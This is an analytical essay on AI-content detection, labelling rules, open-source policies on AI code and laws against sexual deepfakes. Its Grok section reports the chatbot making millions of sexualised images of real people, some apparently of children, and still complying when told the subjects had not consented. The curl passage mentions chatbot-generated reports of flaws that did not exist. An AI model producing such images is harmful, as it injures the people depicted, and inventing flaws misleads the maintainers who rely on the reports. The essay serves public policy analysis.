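Detection software doesn't need the cooperation of the company whose AI wrote the text. Its developers train it on human and machine writing, and it estimates which of the two a new text resembles. Early detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023, six months after reporting that it caught only 26 per cent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text.

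In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61 per cent of the essays as AI-generated, and all seven mislabelled the same 18. They rarely mislabelled essays by American eighth-graders. The difference arises partly because detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary.

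Commercial detectors have improved a lot since then. GPTZero later reported wrongly flagging 1.1 per cent of the same TOEFL essays, though those essays have been public for years and a company can tune its product to them. In 2025 Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, tested several detectors on nearly 2,000 human passages and AI versions of them. Pangram, a commercial product, made almost no errors on medium and long passages, while an open-source detector did far worse. But when Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors in 2024 on a collection of more than six million AI texts, accuracy fell sharply if the text came from a model the detector hadn't seen or if somebody had altered it.

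Even a good detector will wrongly flag many people if it is used on enough innocent ones. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023, noting that its students had submitted 75,000 papers the year before and that a 1 per cent error rate would have meant about 750 false accusations. Students also have a hard time rebutting a detector's score because it comes with no evidence that a teacher could check.

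Editing and copying weaken all these methods. Open models weaken them too, because anyone can download the weights, run the model with software they control and leave the mark out. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works on video evidence, asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models while the EU code was in draft. A law can require the original developer to include a watermark, but it can hardly be enforced on every copy. Labels therefore work best on content from people who aren't trying to hide its source, just as the export rules on encryption worked best on Netscape.

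### Who actually labels

Before these laws took effect, most companies didn't label reliably even when they had promised to. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators. Only 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking, and 18 per cent had visible labels for deepfakes.

The platforms did little better. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated items on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found that the platforms labelled only about 30 per cent. *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with C2PA metadata, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, in a notice in the description that they had to click to see.

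The *Post*'s test is the more revealing one because the files contained metadata that the platforms only had to keep and display. China already requires platforms to do this, and California will from January 2027. In Europe, Article 50 applies to providers of AI generators and to professional users, so a platform that deletes the metadata from somebody else's video does not break that article.

Both audits are more than a year old, and neither can show how the companies have responded to Article 50 or SB 942. A new audit would be cheap. An official can generate an image with each popular tool, check it for the mark, upload it to each platform and check again, without needing a subpoena or a complaint. This makes generators and platforms far easier to police than New York employers, because outsiders cannot see how those employers use hiring software.

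### What readers do with a label

Labels affect what people believe, but often not in the way lawmakers want. In a 2024 study, Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in America and Britain and told some of them that AI had written a headline. People rated headlines labelled this way as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, and even when a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

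In experiments with more than 7,500 Americans, Wittenberg and colleagues found in 2025 that labels describing how a post was made lowered belief in it, even when its claim was accurate. Labels that warn of deception raise a different problem, because they require someone to decide what is deceptive.

Readers seem to treat "AI-generated" as a mild warning that the content may be false. This is reasonable for a picture of an event, since a generated picture can't be evidence that the event took place. It makes less sense for an accurate article that a reporter translated with a chatbot. This interpretation also gives honest publishers a reason to avoid the label, and the EU's exemption for reviewed text lets them do so legally.

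Labels may do very little to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. In 2025, Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, which moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label naming AI as the author believed it, but the label didn't make the argument measurably less persuasive. That isn't necessarily a failure, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. But supporters of labelling laws should not expect them to protect voters from machine-written propaganda.

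Deepfake videos are more worrying because a label may reduce the harm to the person depicted without removing it. Clark and Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, showed people a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants who had read a warning and believed the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt.

Partial labelling can also mislead. When Pennycook and colleagues attached warnings to some false headlines in a study published in 2020, participants became more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning. If platforms label 30 per cent of AI images, viewers may assume that the other 70 per cent are photographs. China's "suspected" notices reduce this problem by extending labels to doubtful cases, but this also means that more genuine work is labelled by mistake.

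### The ruling against California's election-deepfake law

American lawmakers have less freedom than European or Chinese ones to require labels on political speech. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as Mr Reagan, made a parody campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. After Elon Musk shared it, California Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal. In September Newsom signed AB 2839, which let candidates, election officials and others sue people who spread materially deceptive election content in the months before a vote. The law allowed parody only with a disclaimer in text at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls said a disclaimer that size would have filled his screen.

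John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state had to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Mendez thought the state could rely more on people answering false speech with true speech, and that existing laws already covered fraud and defamation. The same month, he struck down a companion law that required platforms to remove or label such content, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

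SB 942 is safer from this kind of challenge because it requires companies to record a plain fact about their product, whatever the content, and lets users decide whether to add a visible label. American courts usually give legislatures more room to require factual disclosures from businesses than to make a satirist label a video. But making the visible label optional also limits the law, because someone who wants to deceive voters can decline it.

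### Deezer

A private platform doesn't face these constitutional limits. Deezer, a French music streaming service, scans every uploaded track and identifies those made entirely by AI. When it began reporting figures in January 2025, it received about 10,000 such tracks a day. By October 2026 it received nearly 90,000 a day, and on peak days they made up more than half of all uploads, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

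Deezer allows AI-generated tracks but labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations, so a listener has to look for one or follow a link to hear it. They account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, mostly from people using bots to play their own tracks and collect royalties. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

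Deezer has reduced the gain, G in Becker's formula. Uploading a generated song costs almost nothing, but without recommendations or royalties from bot streams, hardly anybody can make money from it. Deezer also doesn't need to find out who uploaded a track or prove that they lied.

Detection works better for music than for prose. Deezer receives the audio file, a song contains minutes of sound, and most generated music comes from a few programs, chiefly Suno and Udio, that leave regular traces in the signal. Listeners can't hear these traces. In a 2025 Ipsos survey commissioned by Deezer, 97 per cent of 9,000 listeners failed to tell AI music from human music in a short test. Deezer's researchers trained a detector that was 99.8 per cent accurate on their test data. They warned that its accuracy fell when someone altered the audio or used a generator missing from the training data, so Deezer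 will have to keep updating it.

Mistakes still matter at this scale. If Deezer receives about 90,000 human-made tracks on a busy day and mislabels one in a thousand as AI-generated, it wrongly hides 90 of them. Hiding a song is a lighter penalty than banning it, since listeners can still find it and the musician can complain. Deezer also targets only tracks that are entirely AI-generated, which avoids disputes over singers who used AI to clean up a recording.

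### Open-source projects

Open-source software projects, whose code anyone may use and offer to improve, have to make the same decision without a reliable way to detect AI-generated code. Detection is hard because a code change may be only ten lines long, there are often few sensible ways to write it, and the contributor can edit it before submitting it. The EU's marking duty won't help, because source code is exempt.

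*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examined 209 projects with policies on AI contributions. Forty-two prohibited them, 34 allowed them under conditions, and the other 133 permitted them or took no clear position. The sample isn't typical because it included only projects with a policy. Of the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, 118 had one.

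The prohibitions mostly respond to a shortage of reviewers. Thirty-four of the 42 projects complained of the burden on maintainers, the people who check and accept changes. Writing a plausible change used to take effort, which discouraged casual contributors and gave maintainers some reason to think a submission was worth reading. AI has made plausible changes easy to write, but reviewing them takes as long as before. The maintainer of XScreenSaver, a collection of screensavers, says, "If you didn't bother writing it, I'm not going to bother reading it."

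Twenty-four of the 42 projects cited copyright, because a model may reproduce code from its training data that carries a licence the project can't accept. Fifteen said that contributors must certify their right to submit the code, which they can't honestly do if they don't know where it came from. Better models would ease the complaints about quality but not these two objections. Eight projects objected on ethical grounds, such as AI's energy use or its reliance on low-paid workers.

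Maintainers can't prove that AI wrote a change, so a ban works mainly on honest people. It still gives maintainers a reason to close a suspicious submission without a long argument, and contributors who care about their reputation in the project will usually follow it. But a maintainer may wrongly accuse a newcomer who just writes awkwardly, and drive away a future contributor.

All 34 projects with conditional rules require contributors to understand what they submit. A maintainer can test compliance with this quality rule by asking why the change works, but the test is weaker now that a contributor can paste the question into a chatbot and send back the answer. Jellyfin, a media server project, therefore forbids AI-written comments and bug reports, although it allows AI-assisted code. That ban is as hard to enforce as a ban on AI-assisted code would be.

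Several projects that accept AI code are stricter about bug reports. NumPy and SciPy, widely used scientific libraries, let contributors submit AI code if they disclose it, but don't allow AI-written descriptions of bugs. Automated tests can catch much faulty code, but a maintainer may have to spend hours trying to reproduce a bug before concluding that it doesn't exist.

Other rules avoid the need to determine whether AI produced a contribution. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, accepts only work on problems its maintainers have already agreed to address, so a stranger can't submit fifty unrequested changes. Ghostty, a terminal program, exempts maintainers from its AI rules because they have earned trust. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, reserves its easiest tasks for people who want to learn and forbids contributors from using AI to complete them. Maintainers can't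 reliably detect violations of LLVM's rule either, but someone who breaks it gains little beyond a small entry on their contribution record.

The curl project, whose software transfers data for billions of devices, had a harder problem because it paid for reports of security flaws. Its maintainers received a stream of convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist, many apparently from chatbots. Threatening to ban the senders didn't stop the reports, since a banned person could open another account. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

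## Sexual deepfakes: banning the tool and banning the image

Labelling a sexual deepfake as AI-generated does little for the woman it depicts, because she never agreed to the image and wants it removed. Governments have responded with output-use rules that punish people who publish such images and require platforms to remove them. Some have added capability bans on nudification tools, which alter photographs to make people appear naked.

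### Publishing without consent

The main American output-use rule is U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became law on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish online a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person. That means an intimate image that somebody made or altered with AI or any other technology, and that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must prove four things:

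- The person did not consent to publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it.

The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the person depicted is under 18. In cases involving a minor, prosecutors need to prove only that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to sexually arouse someone.

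The Act contains a parallel offence for real images with the same maximum sentences, so provenance matters much less here than in a dispute over evidence. Suppose a man posts a nude picture of his former girlfriend. She says it is fake, and he says she sent it to him. His story doesn't help him much, because under the Act consent to making a picture, or sending it to one person, is not consent to publishing it. The jury still has to decide which offence fits. The picture doesn't show where it came from or whether she consented to its publication, but she can testify about whether she ever posed and whether she consented.

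A few differences between real and fake images remain. Threatening to publish a fake of an adult carries up to 18 months in prison, against two years for a real image. A publisher might also argue that a fake with a large "AI-generated" caption falls outside the definition because it can be distinguished from a real picture. Fakes also often put one woman's face on another woman's body, and the woman whose body is shown can use the Act only if something such as a birthmark identifies her.

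Other countries punish people at an earlier stage. England and Wales criminalised sharing sexual deepfakes without consent in January 2024, and creating or requesting them without consent in February 2026. South Korea went further in September 2024 and criminalised possessing or watching them. Korean police identified 682 suspects in deepfake sex crimes that year, about 80 per cent of them teenagers. The threat of years in prison is a poor way to deal with something a 15-year-old may have done in a few minutes on a phone, which is one reason to look at platforms and tools as well.

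### Removal within 48 hours

The second part of the American Act took effect on 19 May 2026. It requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The duty covers services that mainly host users' posts and sites that regularly publish such images. The victim must sign the request, say where the image is, state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent and give contact details. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty, and its guidance confirms that the duty applies to images "real or fake".

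The FTC began by sending letters reminding 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations. On 20 May it warned 12 nudification sites that they seemed to offer victims no way to request removal, and that each violation could cost up to $53,088, according to the agency. In September it published instructions for reporting a platform that ignores a removal request (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)). It is not known to have sued anyone under the Act.

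The letters to the nudification sites applied an output-use rule to toolmakers, and the rule fits them badly. A site could comply by adding a removal form and keep making the images. A site that delivers images to its customers and has no public gallery could argue that the removal duty doesn't apply to it.

There is good evidence that platforms act faster when the law gives them a reason. In a 2024 study, Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented women on X. They reported half as copyright violations and half under X's policy on nudity without consent. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks. American copyright law can make a platform liable for ignoring a valid notice, and in 2024 no federal law did the same for intimate images. Nobody has yet published a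 similar test of the 48-hour rule.

Even perfect compliance comes late. Suppose, with invented figures, that the number of people looking at a picture halves every 12 hours. The share of its eventual views that have happened after t hours is

1 − 2^(−t/12)

If the victim hears about the picture after a day and the platform takes the full 48 hours, t is 72 and about 98 per cent of the views happen before the picture comes down. If a friend tells her after six hours and the platform takes two, the figure is 37 per cent. The victim's delay in finding out matters as much as the platform's delay in acting, but the law can shorten only the platform's. Later removal still helps, because it stops an employer or a new partner from finding the picture years afterwards. But the platform has to look only for identical copies, so if somebody crops the picture and posts it again, the victim has to start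 over.

### False requests

The usual objection to the removal duty is that platforms will delete lawful material. A platform isn't liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but it risks a fine if it keeps an unlawful one. If a moderator thinks a complaint has only a 1 per cent chance of being justified, the expected penalty for ignoring it could still be about $531, far more than one post earns. The true figure is lower, because this assumes the FTC would find out and consider the refusal unreasonable, but removing the post costs the platform almost nothing.

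The removal duty also lacks the criminal offence's exception for matters of public concern, so someone could use it to remove a news photograph of a naked protester. Adult performers are at greater risk, since a rival or former partner can falsely claim to represent one of them, and a moderator can't tell from a video whether the performer consented. Copyright law lets the poster object and makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does neither. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, notes that advocates for online speech have warned of misuse and censorship since before the deadline took effect.

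Supporters can reply that the duty covers a small category of content that moderators can usually recognise at a glance, unlike defamation or most copyright disputes. Wrongly removing a nude picture for a week also does less harm than leaving up a fake one. These are good reasons to keep the 48-hour limit, but they don't justify omitting a penalty for false requests, which Congress could add without slowing the removal of deepfakes.

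### Convictions so far

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes a campaign against at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025. Strahler sent one victim's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father. He also used the faces of local boys to make obscene images. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

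Most of that sentence must rest on older laws, because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children. The Act became law only weeks before federal agents arrested him, so it covered only the end of the campaign. Local police had already charged him with misdemeanours, and he went on harassing women after his release. The FBI's involvement seems to have stopped him, although the new offence gave federal prosecutors one more reason to get involved.

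In May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men with posting thousands of sexual deepfakes, whose victims included politicians and people the men knew (Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*). In June the government used the Act's forfeiture powers to seize two web addresses. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), French investigators linked the site to about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, with 4 million views a month. Police in Nice arrested a man they accused of being an administrator. The government could seize the addresses without the operator's cooperation because they ended in .com, a suffix that an American company manages.

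By July, three prosecutions under the Act had succeeded, all against men who had targeted several women, according to a Court Watch report summarised in Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Court Watch doubted that the Act would do much about a former boyfriend or classmate who makes one picture. That seems right, because a federal prosecutor will rarely spend months on a single image, and a two-year maximum sentence doesn't deter much if the chance of prosecution is tiny.

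### Grok in January 2026

At the end of 2025, users of X found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would edit photographs of other people to put them in bikinis or otherwise undress them, and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's images that it had made about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center didn't examine the users' requests, so its total includes some pictures of invented people and some that their subjects had wanted. *The New York Times* separately estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

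The 48-hour rule was not yet in force, but it would have worked poorly. At that rate, a platform that took the full 48 hours to remove an image would have had about 545,000 new ones by then. Most of the images may also have fallen outside the Act, whose definition of an intimate image requires uncovered genitals, an uncovered female nipple or sexual conduct. A realistic picture of a colleague in a transparent bikini might qualify, but one in an ordinary bikini would not. It was also unclear who had published the images, since users requested them but Grok's own account posted them.

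Regulators reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop on 16 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January. X first let only paying subscribers make images in public replies, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The threat of losing a whole country's users apparently brought these changes faster than any court could have. No ban on nudification tools was in force in any of these places.

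When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the change, using photographs of themselves and each other, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even though the reporters often told it that the subject had not consented. Masnick (2026), who runs the technology site Techdirt, reports that police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X itself reported them. Victims are suing xAI, and xAI is suing users who it says got around its safeguards.

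### Banning the tools

In May 2026 Minnesota became the first American state to ban nudification technology outright. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program to let users "nudify" a picture with it, or to do so for them. To nudify means to alter or generate an image to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original didn't show, realistically enough for a reasonable viewer to believe the part is that person's. The law also bans advertising such a service. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each use, and victims can sue for up to three times their losses.

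The law exempts tools that require a user's own technical or artistic skill, which protects ordinary photo-editing software. The exemption will cover less of that software as it improves. An editor that once required users to paint every shadow by hand may now do the same work from one typed instruction, and the company that sells it would become liable even if it never meant to make a nudification tool.

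The European Union's own prohibition, added to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that a company markets for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers systems released without reasonable safeguards against such use. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

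The British government announced a ban on creating and supplying nudification tools in December 2025, and said the following month that it would legislate through its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers said the ban was aimed at apps with no other purpose. Such a ban is easy to justify and apply, but it wouldn't have covered Grok, because Grok also writes code and answers questions.

| Rule | What it forbids | Depends on consent? | Stage in December 2026 |
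|---|---|---|---|
| US offence | Publishing, or threatening to | Yes, for adults | In force since May 2025 |
| US removal duty | Leaving an image up for 48 hours after a request | Yes | In force since May 2026 |
| English offence | Creating an image or requesting one | Yes | In force since February 2026 |
| Minnesota ban | Letting people use a tool | No | Suspended since October 2026 |
| EU ban | Supplying a tool for this purpose, or without safeguards | Yes, for adults | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

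### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota ban

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. Two days later it asked for an emergency order, and Judge Donovan Frank refused because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 4 September he refused a longer-lasting injunction. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

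On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region suspended the law while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. Frank had decided the request mainly on delay and harm, so no judge has yet explained whether the ban is constitutional.

Masnick, who thinks people who use these apps deserve contempt, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". The text supports the criticism. It never mentions consent, so it covers a model who wants to alter photographs of herself. Minnesota's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, so a clothes shop's program for showing customers in shorts might break the law. The ban also applies to owners who didn't know what a user was doing. If, to use invented figures, people tried to misuse a general-purpose image generator 100,000 times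 a month and its filters stopped 99.9 per cent of the attempts, the remaining 100 images would expose the company to penalties of up to $50 million a month.

The state could answer that a company whose filters rarely fail doesn't "allow" the misuse, and that $500,000 is a maximum. It told the appeals court that it acted because of a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with products like Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). xAI says the generator has "rigorous protections" against making such images of real people. A court that followed the reasoning in *Corley*, the case about software for unlocking DVDs, would consider what the tool does as well as the images as expression.

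Rules on publishing have held up better in court. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's law against distributing real intimate images without consent, partly because it was limited to private images that people had not agreed to share. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. Minnesota's ban covers only images of real people, which helps the state, but it applies even if the subject agreed and nobody else ever sees the picture. An exception for consent and a requirement that the owner knew, or failed to take reasonable precautions, would answer most of the objection. The EU's version works roughly that way.

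### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

Most nudification sites depend on ordinary companies to stay in business. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025 ten of them had gone offline or blocked Californians, and one company had paid $100,000 to settle. The city relied on existing laws, including California's unfair competition law, rather than a ban on the tools.

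In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudification sites with a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month and estimated that they could be earning up to $36 million a year. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 let customers log in with a Google account. Comparing these figures with San Francisco's can't show whether the city's suit reduced use, because the city counted visits and Indicator counted visitors.

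App stores have been just as important. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Together they had about 705 million downloads, but many had other uses, so most of the downloads probably had nothing to do with nudity. Both companies removed some of the apps after the group contacted them. In an earlier survey of about 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child protection charity, 2 per cent admitted making a sexual deepfake, and 70 per cent of that small group had got the app from their phone's app store. Teenagers who can't find a tool there may well not look further.

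Pressure on suppliers can close a site that courts cannot reach. The largest site for sharing sexual deepfakes shut down in May 2025 after a company it relied on stopped serving it. A California law in force since January 2026 puts legal pressure on suppliers by presuming that they are knowingly helping a deepfake pornography service if they keep serving it for 30 days after a prosecutor sends evidence. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes a wider shift among states from punishing users to restricting operators. A hosting firm can refuse a customer without knowing which images are fake, but some firms will drop lawful adult sites to be safe, as card companies have done for years.

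### Copies already downloaded

Bans on tools and pressure on suppliers cannot recall software that people already have. Developers have released powerful image models for anyone to download, and others have adapted them to imitate particular people. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 such adaptations on public sites in 2025, with almost 15 million downloads. Of the adaptations they could identify, 96 per cent depicted women. A model-sharing site can delete its copy, and one large site banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment firms. But downloaded copies still work, just as copies of PGP did after it left the United States.

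A law against publishing sexual deepfakes applies whichever tool made the image, including one of those copies. But it can be enforced only if the image is published and somebody notices. A man who makes an image of a neighbour and keeps it on his computer breaks no federal publishing law. England's creation offence covers this, but police would normally find the image only when searching the computer for something else.

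Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, so removing any one tool would have made little difference to him. Tool bans are more likely to affect a schoolboy who would have used the first free app he found. His pictures would mostly have spread through private group chats, where the platform may never detect them and the girl they depict may not know what to report.
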